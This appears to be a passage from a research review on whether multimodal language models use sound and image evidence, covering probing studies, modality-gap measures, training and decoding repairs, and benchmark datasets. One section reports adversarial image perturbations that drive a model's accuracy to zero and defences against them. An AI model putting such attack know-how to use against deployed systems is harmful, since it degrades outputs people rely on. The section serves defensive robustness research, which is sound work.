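In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) combined the logit lens, attention analysis and blocking, mainly on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni. Half of their 500 videos had the original sound and half had sound from another video. They asked the model to describe what it saw and heard, and a language model graded the description against reference captions. The score for sound was 60% on the original videos and 23% on those with swapped sound.

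They then applied the logit lens to the audio tokens. In the last five layers, many tokens decoded to words for the sound's source, such as "horse" or "keyboard", sometimes in Chinese. On the swapped videos, these words scored 61.4%. Comparing this with 23% overstates the difference, because the higher score measures only whether the right sounds appear among the decoded words, while a description must give a single account. But the right words would rarely appear for a sound unrelated to the picture unless information about the sound had reached the language model.

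The model's late connections to audio mattered, although its attention weights seem to suggest that it stops using sound early. When the researchers asked only about the sound of the swapped videos, blocking audio in nine consecutive layers near the end cut the score by up to half. The attention weights come from a prompt about both sound and picture. While the model wrote, audio tokens received 40–50% of its attention in the first few layers and almost none later, whereas video tokens received 20–40% in layers 15 to 30. The audio weights may have been higher when the prompt mentioned only sound.

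Blocking the video in the final layers improved the descriptions of the sound by a relative 50% or so. Selvakumar and colleagues say that this approached the level for matched videos. A 50% increase from 23% would reach only about 35%, but the blocking test used a different prompt and may have started from a different score. The result is still the most direct evidence for the unused-evidence explanation, because the model described the sound better once the picture had less influence, even though the recording and its encoding stayed the same.

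On matched videos, blocking the audio lowered the score for sound by only about 10%, apparently because the model could infer most sounds from the picture. To find out where this habit comes from, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that doesn't accept sound, the same video and the words Qwen2.5-Omni had written so far. For 66% of the tokens describing sounds, Qwen2.5-VL's top choice matched Qwen2.5-Omni's, and for 85%, Qwen2.5-Omni's token was among Qwen2.5-VL's top three. In one video, a helicopter flew over a city while the soundtrack contained a crying baby and a child speaking. Qwen2.5-Omni described the helicopter's sound as "clear and distinct", as the vision-only model would have predicted.

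Selvakumar and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from training dominated by pictures. That is plausible, but the 85% overstates how much the picture contributed, because Qwen2.5-VL also received the earlier words of the description. For example, "speaking" is easy to predict after "a child is" without any picture.

### Probing for false details

Nguyen and colleagues used their film questions with one false detail to test whether the model registers evidence it doesn't use. They trained probes to distinguish these questions from accurate ones, using the vector at the last token of the input, just before the model answers. They put all the questions about a given clip in either the training set or the test set, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the clip.

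The wording of the questions partly reveals the answers. A classifier using only that wording was right 73.4% of the time for details about the picture and 71.4% for details about the sound. Nguyen and colleagues therefore removed the part of each vector that text features could predict and retrained the probes. The table shows both results beside the share of false details that each model rejected.

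| Model | Picture: probe | Picture: probe without text features | Picture: model rejected | Sound: probe | Sound: probe without text features | Sound: model rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLA | 84.0% | 79.0% | 6.8% | 77.8% | 67.7% | 0.0% |
| OmniVinci | 84.4% | 78.9% | 6.6% | 78.8% | 66.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 86.0% | 77.7% | 16.0% | 75.6% | 67.0% | 0.6% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 83.2% | 78.7% | 9.0% | 78.6% | 69.5% | 6.6% |
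| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | 84.4% | 76.7% | 9.0% | 76.3% | 65.6% | 0.0% |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 83.5% | 80.7% | 16.2% | 77.1% | 65.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 76.5% | 79.8% | 72.8% | 64.9% | 65.0% | 23.6% |

For details about the picture, every corrected probe still scores three to seven points above the text classifier. This is fairly good evidence that the models encode something about the mismatch, though the same model run without the clip would be a stronger control than a text classifier.

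The evidence for sound is much weaker. All seven corrected probes for sound do worse than the text classifier. The data also contained two accurate questions for every false one, so always answering "accurate" would be right 67% of the time. If the published figures are plain accuracies, the corrected probes barely beat that rate or fall below it. These results are compatible with the models having lost the information in the sound.

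The table leaves out Baichuan-Omni-1.5, whose probes scored between 98.7% and 100%. Its signal peaked in the second layer, which seems very early for a comparison between a film and a question, so I'd be wary of reading much into these scores. Nguyen and colleagues also exclude the model from their comparison of picture and sound. Qwen3-Omni rejected by far the most false details even though its uncorrected probes were the least accurate, so probe accuracy alone is not enough to predict what a model will do.

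The logit lens adds little support for the idea that models register the evidence they ignore. In the seven models that seldom rejected false details, the average probability of the right rejection peaked at 0.21 for pictures and 0.06 for sound, so the models don't seem to form the correct answer and then discard it. The right rejection ranked second for only 25.8% of false picture details and 20.2% of false sound details. For sound, it would rank second about 20% of the time by chance, because there were six options and it almost never ranked first.

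Nguyen and colleagues also used the probe's signal to adjust the models' answers. They trained a small network on 500 of the 2,000 questions to estimate whether a question contained a false detail, and raised the scores of the two rejection options according to that estimate. Across the eight models, average accuracy over the two question types, accurate and false-detail, rose from 38.0% to 53.0%. When they limited the loss of accuracy on accurate questions to three points, the average rose by 9.9 points.

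So the internal states contain enough information to support better answers. But the added network learned what to look for from labelled examples and may have relied partly on wording, so the gain doesn't establish that the original model had detected a contradiction. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that the probes don't show that a model has located the false detail.

### When the answer settles

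If a model has the evidence but doesn't use it, there may be a layer at which its answer stops depending on that evidence. Sudheer and colleagues looked for such a layer in VideoLLaMA2-7B. They applied the logit lens to 1,281 examples with conflicting sound and picture, and recorded the layer after which the top prediction no longer changed. The prediction settled around layer 25.5, close to the end of the network.

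On 100 of the examples, Sudheer and colleagues also switched off attention heads one at a time in layers 14 to 27. An attention head is a unit within a layer that moves information between tokens. Switching off any one of 21 heads, clustered in layers 15 to 18, made the model fail more often. The researchers infer that the model detects the conflict in those layers and then overrides it.

This evidence is thin. A head qualified if switching it off raised the failure rate by one percentage point, which is one extra failure in 100 examples. An answer also counted as a failure if it didn't exactly match the expected "Yes" or "No", so some heads may affect the answer's format. The logit-lens test used only conflicting examples, so it can't show whether answers settle earlier when sound and picture agree, as they would if late settling were specific to conflict. Sudheer and colleagues call the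 link correlational and say that late settling may just reflect information moving through the network.

### Probing for mirages

Ben-Levi and colleagues tested whether a model's internal states can be used to identify answers that would have been the same without the image. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it needed an image when it wasn't given one. They then had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. Sometimes one wording led to a mirage-like answer and another didn't, which gave them pairs of examples with the same image and almost the same question.

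Linear probes trained on these pairs, using the main vectors inside Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, were right 57–75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They beat a classifier trained on the text of the responses by 1–13 percentage points. Probes on the difference between a model's states with and without the image were much more accurate, at 71–97%. But the label depends on how similar the two responses are, and similar responses tend to produce similar states, so these probes may largely be recovering the definition of the label.

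As with blind baselines, the label also can't establish that a model ignored an image it was given.

Ben-Levi and colleagues found no signal in the vision encoder or the connector. For the pairs, the design guarantees this result, because both questions come with the same image and a standard encoder processes the image without the question. The missing signal therefore does not show whether the image reached the language model in usable form.

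Their hypothesis that some mirages involve a false internal image rests partly on how much the question helps the model. They measure this as

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on the academic questions of MMMU-Pro but −0.41 on the radiology questions of VQA-RAD, so the radiology questions on average made the correct answer less likely. The researchers infer that text patterns can't explain the radiology mirages. But text patterns can also lead a model to write a confident wrong answer. Nobody has intervened on the supposed false image to see whether the answer changes.

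### Measures of internal alignment

Evidence can also reach the language model as vectors that relate poorly to the corresponding text. Researchers measure this relation in several ways:

- Centroid distance is the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. It measures the size of the modality gap.
- Cosine similarity, u·v ÷ (‖u‖‖v‖), measures how closely two vectors u and v point in the same direction, for example those for a photograph of a tram and the word "tram".
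- Neighbourhood overlap measures whether the same items are close together in both modalities. If the tram photograph is near photographs of buses and trains, the word "tram" should be near "bus" and "train". CKNNA is one such measure.

A model can match images to the right words even when its modality gap, the distance between the centroids of its image and word vectors, is large. Suppose the photographs of a tram and a bus have the vectors (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), and the words "tram" and "bus" have (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The distance between the centroids is 2, which is greater than the distance of 1.4 between the two words. But the tram photograph still matches the right word, because its cosine similarity is 0.45 to "tram" and zero to "bus".

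Van Sprang and colleagues tested whether models with better-matched representations are also more consistent on REST, their benchmark of questions given as text and as images. They took 1,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet, along with pictures of the written labels and the labels as text. For each item, they averaged the vectors of its tokens and used cosine similarity to find its closest counterpart in the other modality:

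similarity score = items whose closest counterpart is the correct one ÷ all items

They calculated this at every layer and kept the highest score. Among the open models, those with higher scores tended to give the same answer more often across the different forms of a question. Pictures of written labels matched the words better than photographs did.

This correlation fits the view that inconsistency begins with the representations, but it has other explanations. REST included only 11 open models, ranging from very weak to fairly strong. A generally better model might have both better-matched vectors and more stable reasoning, without one causing the other. Van Sprang and colleagues leave the question of cause open.

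They also suggest that inconsistent reasoning arises when text and images occupy distinct regions of the representation space. Their score doesn't measure this separation, so in the example with the tram and the bus it would be a perfect 100% despite the large gap.

### Changing how the image enters

Qwen2.5-VL leans slightly towards passages given as images, and LLaVA-v1.6 towards text. The two models prepare images differently, so Lee and colleagues swapped the preparation, changing the input but not the models' weights.

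When Qwen received images in LLaVA's style, as an overall view plus close-ups of 336 by 336 pixels, its image-over-text gap on NQ-SWAP fell from 9.71 to −37.23. Qwen went from following image passages about 1.2 times as often as text passages to following them less than half as often. LLaVA's gap was −34.92, and resizing its images by Qwen's rule moved the gap only to −30.91.

The baseline of 9.71 doesn't match the main results for the same dataset, which are 3.80 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 5.49 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The difference is small compared with a shift of 47 points.

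The swap is good evidence that input processing can greatly change which source a model follows. Lee and colleagues also say that changing the input processing is sufficient to reproduce LLaVA's preference in Qwen. A simpler possibility is that Qwen read the passages less well because it had not trained on images prepared this way. It would then follow them less often, and the match with LLaVA's number would be partly a coincidence. Testing how well Qwen transcribes the newly prepared images would help to separate these possibilities. The small effect in the other direction also suggests that LLaVA's preference for text has other causes, and Lee and colleagues say that preprocessing is only one factor.

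### Does a smaller modality gap improve behaviour?

In *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say*, An, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried two existing methods for closing the modality gap, one that shifts the modalities' vectors closer together and one that standardises them. Both methods left accuracy, which started at about 35%, and the model's modality preference largely unchanged. This suggests that the gap is not the main obstacle to answering better and relying on the inputs more evenly.

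The result from An and colleagues is less surprising given the geometry. In the earlier example, subtracting 2 from the third number of each photograph's vector would close the gap completely, but each photograph already matched the right word. A language model can also learn to adjust for a constant difference between modalities. Systems such as CLIP compare image and text vectors directly, so they may benefit more from a smaller gap. Van Sprang and colleagues cite a study in which reducing CLIP's gap during training improved its performance on other tasks. The result from An and colleagues is therefore evidence against closing the gap in a finished model, but it is weaker evidence about training one with a smaller gap.

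An and colleagues argue that the relation between the inputs and the answer matters more than the relation between the inputs. They compare each input token's vector hⱼ with the vectors rₖ of all the tokens in the response, and keep the highest similarity:

TMA(j) = maxₖ cos(hⱼ, rₖ)

Text tokens had higher token-level modality alignment (TMA) than video or audio tokens and received much more attention, even when the text was irrelevant to the question and wherever the researchers inserted it. Masking input tokens barely affected the model's ability to report what was in the input, but it reduced accuracy on questions that required using that information, especially when the masked tokens had high TMA.

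But higher alignment with the response didn't always mean better answers. As the researchers added modalities, average TMA rose while accuracy on the reasoning questions fell. They point out that TMA also became more uneven, so some tokens may have become relatively harder to use. That explanation could be right, but average TMA is still a poor predictor of performance.

Giving the model written descriptions of the sound was a better test of the two explanations. Correct descriptions raised accuracy by 13 points, but they may have supplied information that the model had never extracted. Descriptions that the model wrote itself raised accuracy by up to 8 points, compared with 3 points for letting it reconsider its first answer. Since the model wrote those descriptions from the same recording, it could already extract at least some of the information it had failed to use.

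Aligning sound and picture in time didn't improve accuracy in the one direct test covered here. When Sudheer and colleagues placed each audio token next to the video frame it belonged to, accuracy stayed at about 49%, while the share of "yes" answers fell from 56% to 48%.

### Small models and missing interventions

Models probably lose the evidence in some cases and register it without using it in others. Support for the second explanation is strongest where an intervention changed the answer, as when Selvakumar and colleagues blocked the video, and where probes detected contradictions between a question and a picture. For false details about sound, the probe results are too weak to rule out that the evidence was lost.

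Nearly all of these findings come from small open models, because researchers need access to a model's internal states to probe or block them. Most have between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest have about 30 billion. Nguyen and colleagues extend their conclusion to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they could examine only its answers. Since it rejected many accurate questions as well as false ones, its main problem with pictures looks more like a tendency to reject questions too readily than a failure to use evidence it has registered.

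More probing of the same kind won't establish the causes. Van Sprang and colleagues suggest training representations to be more similar and measuring whether consistency improves. Lee and colleagues propose training matched models that differ only in how they prepare images, which would separate the effect of preprocessing from that of unfamiliar input. To test the role of late commitment, Sudheer and colleagues suggest weakening the favoured answer in layers 20 to 24 and checking whether the model then follows the sound and picture.

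## Training and decoding methods that reduce these failures

A training or decoding method can make a model more robust, or it can only shift the model's preference from one modality to another. Suppose a model follows the caption in 80% of conflicts and the photograph in the other 20%, regardless of which is right. It then answers 20% of questions correctly when the caption is wrong and 80% when the photograph is wrong (for example, because it shows a different street). Training that exactly reverses this preference would raise accuracy on wrong captions from 20% to 80% and lower accuracy on wrong photographs from 80% to 20%. Researchers who tested only wrong captions would report a 60-point gain and miss the equal loss. A more robust model would do better on wrong captions without doing worse on wrong photographs.

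### Balancing text and images

Lee and colleagues tested four fixes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They gave the model a typed passage and an image of a printed passage that supported a different answer, and they tested each fix with the two inputs in both orders.

- Prompting added an instruction to consider the textual and visual evidence jointly.
- Fine-tuning used 2,620 examples. In 70% of them, an image of a passage gave a false answer and the model had to give the true one. In the rest, an image and a description disagreed.
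- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the model to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. In all 1,834 pairs, the rejected answer came from a misleading image.
- Steering left the model's weights alone. It took the difference between the average internal states when the model followed text and when it followed images, and added this vector while the model was answering.

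The table gives the image-over-text gap, which is positive when a model follows the image more often than the text and zero when it follows both equally often. The last row gives the result for the same prompting method on GPT-5.4.

| Repair | Image then text | Text then image |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | −68.97 → −17.54 | 73.82 → 45.69 |
| Fine-tuning | −68.97 → −67.07 | 73.82 → 52.04 |
| DPO | −68.89 → −88.08 | 68.47 → 65.57 |
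| Steering, strongest setting | −38.64 → −86.96 | 77.77 → 60.00 |
| Prompting, GPT-5.4 | 1.80 → 71.26 | 63.37 → 80.49 |

DPO and strong steering would both look like improvements in a test that always put the text first, but with the image first they made an existing preference for text much stronger. Averaging the two orders would hide these preferences, because Qwen's original gaps of −68.97 and 73.82 average 2.4, which looks almost balanced.

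The published rates imply that the unmodified Qwen followed the image about 74% of the time when the image came last and 13% when it came first, so it mostly followed whichever passage came last. Most of the fine-tuning examples penalised following a misleading image, and none of those contained a misleading typed passage. It is therefore unsurprising that fine-tuning helped when the image came last and did almost nothing when the text came last. Training with false passages as both images and typed text, in both orders, would test the method better.

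Lee and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning was the most effective repair, but on Qwen, prompting reduced both gaps more than fine-tuning did. Their argument against prompting is based on GPT-5.4, which shifted towards the image in both orders when instructed to consider both sources. This result is a good reason not to rely on one prompt for every model, but it doesn't make fine-tuning the better choice for Qwen.

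A gap of zero isn't enough either, since a model could reach it by following two false passages equally often. So Lee and colleagues also measured how often Qwen followed a single passage shown as an image. Fine-tuning reduced this from 92.9% to 83.3% for false passages and raised it from 80.4% to 83.9% for true ones. Judging by the gaps, the rates for typed passages changed similarly, from about 88% to 83% for false ones and from 75% to 82% for true ones. The training therefore did more than make the model follow images less often, and its effect carried over to a dataset the model hadn't trained on. But the fine-tuned model still followed false passages about as often as true ones.

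### Training on mismatched clips

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 1,207 clips with matching sound and picture and ten mismatched versions of each, for 13,277 clips in all. The model had to answer one question about the picture and one about the sound, so if it always followed the picture, it would get the sound questions wrong on mismatched clips. The table shows its accuracy on their benchmark, MMA-Bench, before and after this training.

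| Condition | Picture question | Sound question |
|---|---|---|
| Matched clip | 76.7% → 94.7% | 46.6% → 88.1% |
| Swapped sound | 58.7% → 94.4% | 25.2% → 79.8% |
| Silence | 71.5% → 95.3% | 54.4% → 16.2% |
| Black frames | 45.3% → 8.5% | 33.7% → 82.5% |
| False caption | 37.8% → 91.9% | 12.0% → 28.6% |
| 10,000 irrelevant tokens | 63.7% → 78.0% | 34.8% → 28.4% |

Accuracy on questions about the sound rose by more than 40 points even when the sound matched the picture, so the model probably also learned the sound classes and the form of the questions. The drop in accuracy from swapping the sound is a better measure of robustness. It shrank from 18 points to less than one on questions about the picture, and from 21 points to about 8 on questions about the sound.

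Chen and colleagues also compare the trained model's 79.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25.0% and conclude that targeted training works better than scale alone. This comparison is unfair because Gemini hadn't trained on the task. A version of Qwen trained only on matched clips would be a more useful comparison.

A lower score is better on sound questions about silent clips and on picture questions about black frames, because the evidence needed to answer is missing. Both scores fell sharply, so the trained model relied much less on the other modality to fill in what was missing. The scores don't show whether it reported the silence or chose a different wrong class. Ahmed and colleagues addressed this more directly by training with refusals as the correct answers.

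The training clips contained no misleading text, so the false captions test whether the benefit extends to a new kind of conflict. It clearly does for the picture, where a false caption lowered the model's score by 39 points before training and by only 3 afterwards. For the sound, the drop grew from 35 points to 60, and the irrelevant tokens also caused a 60-point drop. The model still scored higher with a false caption than it had before training, but only because its score on undisturbed clips had risen so much. Distracting text removed most of what the model had gained in naming sounds.

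The model also improved on AVHBench, a separate benchmark, from 71.7% to 79.9% when the picture might suggest a sound that wasn't there and from about 81% to 85% when the sound might suggest something that wasn't visible. Its score for judging whether sound and picture matched stayed at 49.6%, about the level of guessing, so learning to report each stream separately apparently didn't teach it to compare them.

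### Training models to reject false premises

*Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* compares prompting, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to stop models from accepting a false detail in a question. The prompt instructed the model to check that the image contained what the question mentioned. Supervised fine-tuning used 10,000 questions with reference answers. In reinforcement learning, the model answered 1,000 questions. Each answer received a reward of +1 if another model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged it consistent with the reference answer, and −1 otherwise.

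The table shows hallucination rates as judged by GPT-4o. Llama also rated the responses, but its ratings could favour the reinforcement learning results because it had supplied the training reward.

| Model | Original | Prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.6% | 84.7% | 52.3% | 29.8% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6% | 69.5% | 70.3% | 57.2% |
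| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.0% | 50.0% | 42.8% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.0% | 37.4% | 32.0% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.6% | 60.0% | 32.8% | 16.8% |

Reinforcement learning reduced the rate most for every model. Prompting made the smallest model much worse and left GPT-4o unchanged at 57%.

InstructBLIP's improvement is misleading. Its rate varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 18 points, and its average quality score fell from 1.85 to 1.48 out of 4. During training it began to write long, repetitive and irrelevant responses, which may avoid the false detail but aren't useful.

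These results also don't measure needless objections, because every test question contains a false premise. The original questions, without the false details, would have been a natural control.

The study instead measured how training affected accuracy on nine general benchmarks. Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5 changed little. InstructBLIP lost half its score on one benchmark after supervised fine-tuning and three quarters of its score on two others after reinforcement learning. LLaVA-NeXT improved on HallusionBench, a separate test of hallucination, after either kind of training, which suggests that some of the benefit extends beyond the training questions. But several of the nine benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a model would have little chance to object needlessly.

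### Comparing predictions with and without a modality

Decoding is the step that turns a model's scores for possible next tokens into an answer, and changing it doesn't require retraining. A decoding method can run the same question with and without the sound or picture, then compare the results to see which input is responsible for the answer.

*MAD* (2026) introduced the method on which two newer ones build. MAD first asks the model whether a question needs the sound, the picture or both, and turns the probabilities of those replies into relevance scores r_A, r_V and r_AV. It then runs the question with both inputs, with the sound alone, with the picture alone, and with neither. Deng and colleagues write the combined score for each possible token as

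z = (2 + 2γr_AV) z_AV + (1 − γ[r_AV − r_A]) z_A + (1 − γ[r_AV − r_V]) z_V − γ(r_A + r_V) z_T

Here z_T is the score from the question alone, and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. Subtracting z_T penalises answers that the model would give without any visual or audio input.

Suppose a video shows a tram but only a dog is audible, and the question is "Do you hear a tram bell?" If the relevance scores are 0.8 for sound, 0.1 for the picture and 0.1 for both, and γ is 2.5, the weights are 2.5 for the run with both inputs, 2.75 for sound alone, 1 for the picture alone and −2.25 for the question alone. Suppose also that the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is 1 with both inputs, −1.5 with sound, 2 with the picture and 0.5 with neither. Ordinary decoding uses only the run with both inputs, so it answers "yes". MAD multiplies each difference by its weight and adds the results, which gives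 2.5 − 4.125 + 2 − 1.125 = −0.75, so it answers "no".

CAD, a method by Deng and colleagues, is designed to detect when combining the inputs has done harm. It runs the model on the sound alone, the picture alone and both together. It then calculates a conflict score, C, from the distance between the sound-only and picture-only predictions and the distance between the combined prediction and a weighted average of those two. A second score, B, measures how much intervention is warranted. B is zero if all three runs give the same answer, and high if the sound and picture separately lead to the same confident answer but together lead to another. CAD then moves weight from the combined run to the separate ones in proportion to C × B.

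This rule has a limitation on yes-or-no questions. If the sound and the picture separately lead to the same answer but their combination leads to the opposite one, the combination may have either corrected a mistake or introduced one. Only the confidence of the predictions can separate these cases.

CAD still improved all four models tested, in both directions, on AVHBench and CMM, the earlier benchmark of misleading sounds and pictures. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B rose from 70.9% to 85.0% on CMM and from 76.1% to 84.1% on AVHBench. MAD alone reached 80.6% on CMM and 81.2% on AVHBench, so it accounts for much of the gain.

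When the runs disagree, *PACD* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) normally takes the answer from the more relevant single modality. When they all agree, it checks whether that modality's contribution inside the model's layers supports another answer, and sometimes overrides the shared answer. The table shows accuracy on CMM, with AVCD, an earlier decoding method, for comparison. In each cell, the first number is for questions where the picture might mislead, and the second is for questions where the sound might.

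| Model | Ordinary decoding | AVCD | MAD | PACD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2-AV | 72.3 / 82.3 | 69.8 / 84.8 | 81.3 / 80.5 | 86.5 / 78.3 |
| OmniVinci | 81.0 / 83.8 | 85.5 / 76.3 | 86.0 / 84.8 | 88.5 / 86.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 70.8 / 85.3 | 75.5 / 67.0 | 74.5 / 86.3 | 80.8 / 88.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 66.5 / 70.3 | 72.8 / 66.0 | 76.5 / 84.0 | 85.0 / 89.5 |

AVCD clearly shifted Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's preference toward sound. The model gained nearly 5 points when the picture might mislead it but lost 18 when the sound might. PACD improved three models in both cases, but with it VideoLLaMA2-AV gained 14 points on misleading pictures and lost 4 on misleading sounds.

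PACD's largest gain over MAD was with OmniVinci on SVHalluc, the benchmark of speech and video. All three runs agreed on a wrong answer to 806 of the 2,405 questions. MAD corrected 23 of these and PACD 570. Yet PACD's total accuracy was 9.8 points above MAD's, or about 236 questions, so it must have answered about 310 fewer of the remaining questions correctly than MAD.

PACD's rule for overruling an agreed answer is fairly permissive. At the reference settings, the internal evidence needs to favour the alternative in only two of the last ten layers, and its median can still favour the original answer. OmniVinci started at 50.9% on this benchmark, so it had fewer correct answers to overturn than a more accurate model would. Sun and colleagues chose the settings using about 10% of the questions from each benchmark, so a new task might need labelled examples. On SVHalluc's questions about timing,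 PACD never raised accuracy above 48.5%.

Neither CAD nor PACD reduced accuracy in tests of general video questions. CAD raised VideoLLaMA2-AV's accuracy from 25.9% to 28.8% on one benchmark and from 47.9% to 49.4% on another. PACD raised accuracy by 0.8 to 3.6 points across two models and two benchmarks. MAD, however, lowered three of the four scores in the PACD comparison by up to 2.5 points.

The extra computation these methods need is hard to quantify exactly because the published timings compare them only with each other. *MAD* reports 6.7 seconds per token on Qwen2.5-Omni, compared with 9.5 for AVCD. Sun and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per question for PACD on VideoLLaMA2-AV, compared with 1.41 for MAD, with the same memory use. CAD adds little arithmetic to MAD's runs, but its developers give no timings.

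By a rough estimate, these methods process at least twice as much input as ordinary decoding, because the sound-only and picture-only inputs together contain about as many tokens as the combined input. They process more if the relevance question needs its own run. They must run the model four times for every token of a long answer. PACD also needs access to the model's layers, so it cannot be used through an ordinary commercial API.

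### Training against perturbed and noisy images

If an attack has destroyed the evidence in the encoder, reweighting the predictions can't restore it. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* tested encoders that had trained on perturbed images by putting them into LLaVA-1.5-7B in place of its usual CLIP encoder. Adversarial training looks for the most harmful small change to each image and then trains the model to answer correctly despite it:

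minimise over θ: E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, Q, A) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, δ is the change to image x, and L is the loss on answer A to question Q. During training of the whole model, ε was 4/255 and the search for δ took three steps.

FARE and Sim-CLIP are versions of the CLIP encoder trained this way, with their output kept close to the original's so that existing language models could use them. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the original encoder but was trained on perturbed images and their captions at a much larger scale, and its output did not have to stay close to the original's. The table shows average results on two captioning and four question-answering datasets, with 500 images from each. Captions are scored with CIDEr, which measures similarity to human-written captions and can exceed 100. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and a perturbation budget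 of 8/255.

| Encoder and training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial training of the whole model | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Original CLIP, adversarial training of the whole model | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5% | 0% |

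AdvXLCLIP-L performs much better than FARE under attack and loses less accuracy on clean images, so robustness doesn't have to reduce ordinary accuracy as much as the earlier encoders suggest. A larger version scored 100.0 on clean captions, nearly matching the original CLIP, and 44.2 under attack. The older methods reduced accuracy most on reading text in images, where FARE lowered it from 42.9% to 31.0%, while AdvXLCLIP-L scored 39.0%.

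Adversarial training of the whole model is harder to justify. The most effective version changed the connector and language model but left the encoder alone. With AdvXLCLIP-L, scores rose 4.3 points on attacked questions and fell 2.5 on clean ones. If all errors mattered equally, this training would raise the average score only if more than about 37% of images were under attack, or 68% for captions. Errors caused by an attacker may be far more harmful than ordinary ones, so the training could still be worthwhile in a security application. With the original CLIP encoder, the same training roughly halved the caption score on clean images and gave no protection.

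The measured protection also depends on the attack. Under a weaker attack with the same budget, FARE had a caption score of 39.0, three times its score in the table.

Adding random noise to an image just before the model processes it is a defence that requires less compute than adversarial training. On the original CLIP model, this raised performance on attacked images from near zero to about the level of the robust models and barely affected performance on clean images. The noise seems to disrupt the adversarial perturbation more than the picture itself. It raised the cosine similarity between CLIP's features for attacked and clean images from 0.53 to 0.71, compared with about 0.95 for the adversarially trained model without added noise. The defence still worked when the attacker expected noise and optimised the perturbation over many noisy copies, but it failed against an attacker with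 full knowledge who adapted to the defence.

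## What the datasets and metrics measure

Whether a repair seems to work depends partly on the test. For example, preference training seemed to help Qwen2.5-VL only when the text came first. Other robustness scores also depend on which questions researchers chose, what they counted as a good answer and which models existed at the time.

### The main datasets

Several of the sizes below come from Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison of 14 benchmarks. The last column includes models from later studies that reused a dataset.

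| Dataset | Condition | Modalities | Size | Source material | Scoring | Among the newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom-0 | Missing image | Text only | 200 questions | New questions | AI judge looks for doubt or a mention of the missing image | GPT-5.2 |
| MMMU-Pro, with and without images | Missing image | Text, image | 1,730 questions | Academic questions in 30 subjects | Accuracy, four options | Gemini 3 Pro |
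| MMCBench | Corruption | Text, image, speech | 1,000 difficult images for captioning, plus other sets | Pool of 3 million images; recordings and text | Similarity of outputs | CogVLM |
| VLM-RobustBench | Corruption | Text, image | 1,401 questions in 133 settings | MMBench and MMMU-Pro | Accuracy | Molmo2 |
| Attacked MS-COCO images | Adversarial perturbation | Text, image | 1,000 images, 5,162 questions | MS-COCO | Accuracy; AI ratings of captions | Claude 4.5 |
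| REST | Same content | Text, image | 150 new problems plus three filtered benchmarks | MMLU, ARC, GSM-Symbolic, new equations | Agreement and accuracy | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| REST+ | Same content | Text, image | 1,085 questions in 11 versions | MMLU | Agreement and accuracy | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| XModBench | Same content | Text, image or video, sound | 61,320 questions | Ten existing datasets | Accuracy, four options | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
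| MMMC | False premise | Text, image | 20,000 questions, 2,000 for testing | Visual Genome | Two AI judges | GPT-4o |
| *Words or Vision* questions | Conflict | Text, image | 5,500 questions | Four existing tasks | Accuracy; text preference ratio | GPT-4o |
| ConflictQA and NQ-SWAP, with passages as images | Conflict | Text, images of text | 9,544 and 4,746 items | Model-written and altered passages | Answer matching over three attempts | GPT-5.4 |
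| CMM | Misleading sound or picture | Text, video, sound | 1,200 samples, two questions each | Two existing datasets | Accuracy, yes or no | OmniVinci |
| AVHBench | Conflict | Text, video, sound | 5,302 yes-or-no questions, plus captions | 2,136 videos, about half with swapped sound | Accuracy, yes or no | Qwen2.5-Omni |
| MMA-Bench | Conflict; missing sound or picture | Text, video, sound | 1,316 clips, two questions each | AudioSet | Accuracy | Qwen3-Omni |
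| DAVE | Matching sounds to actions | Text, video, sound | 2,426 samples | First-person videos | Accuracy, multiple choice | OmniVinci |
| C3PO | Combining evidence; conflict | Text, image, video, sound | About 3,400 questions | Eight existing datasets plus generated media | Exact match, then AI judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Researchers have tested all four conditions on text with images, and there are several datasets in which the sound doesn't match the picture. Most other combinations have few datasets or none.

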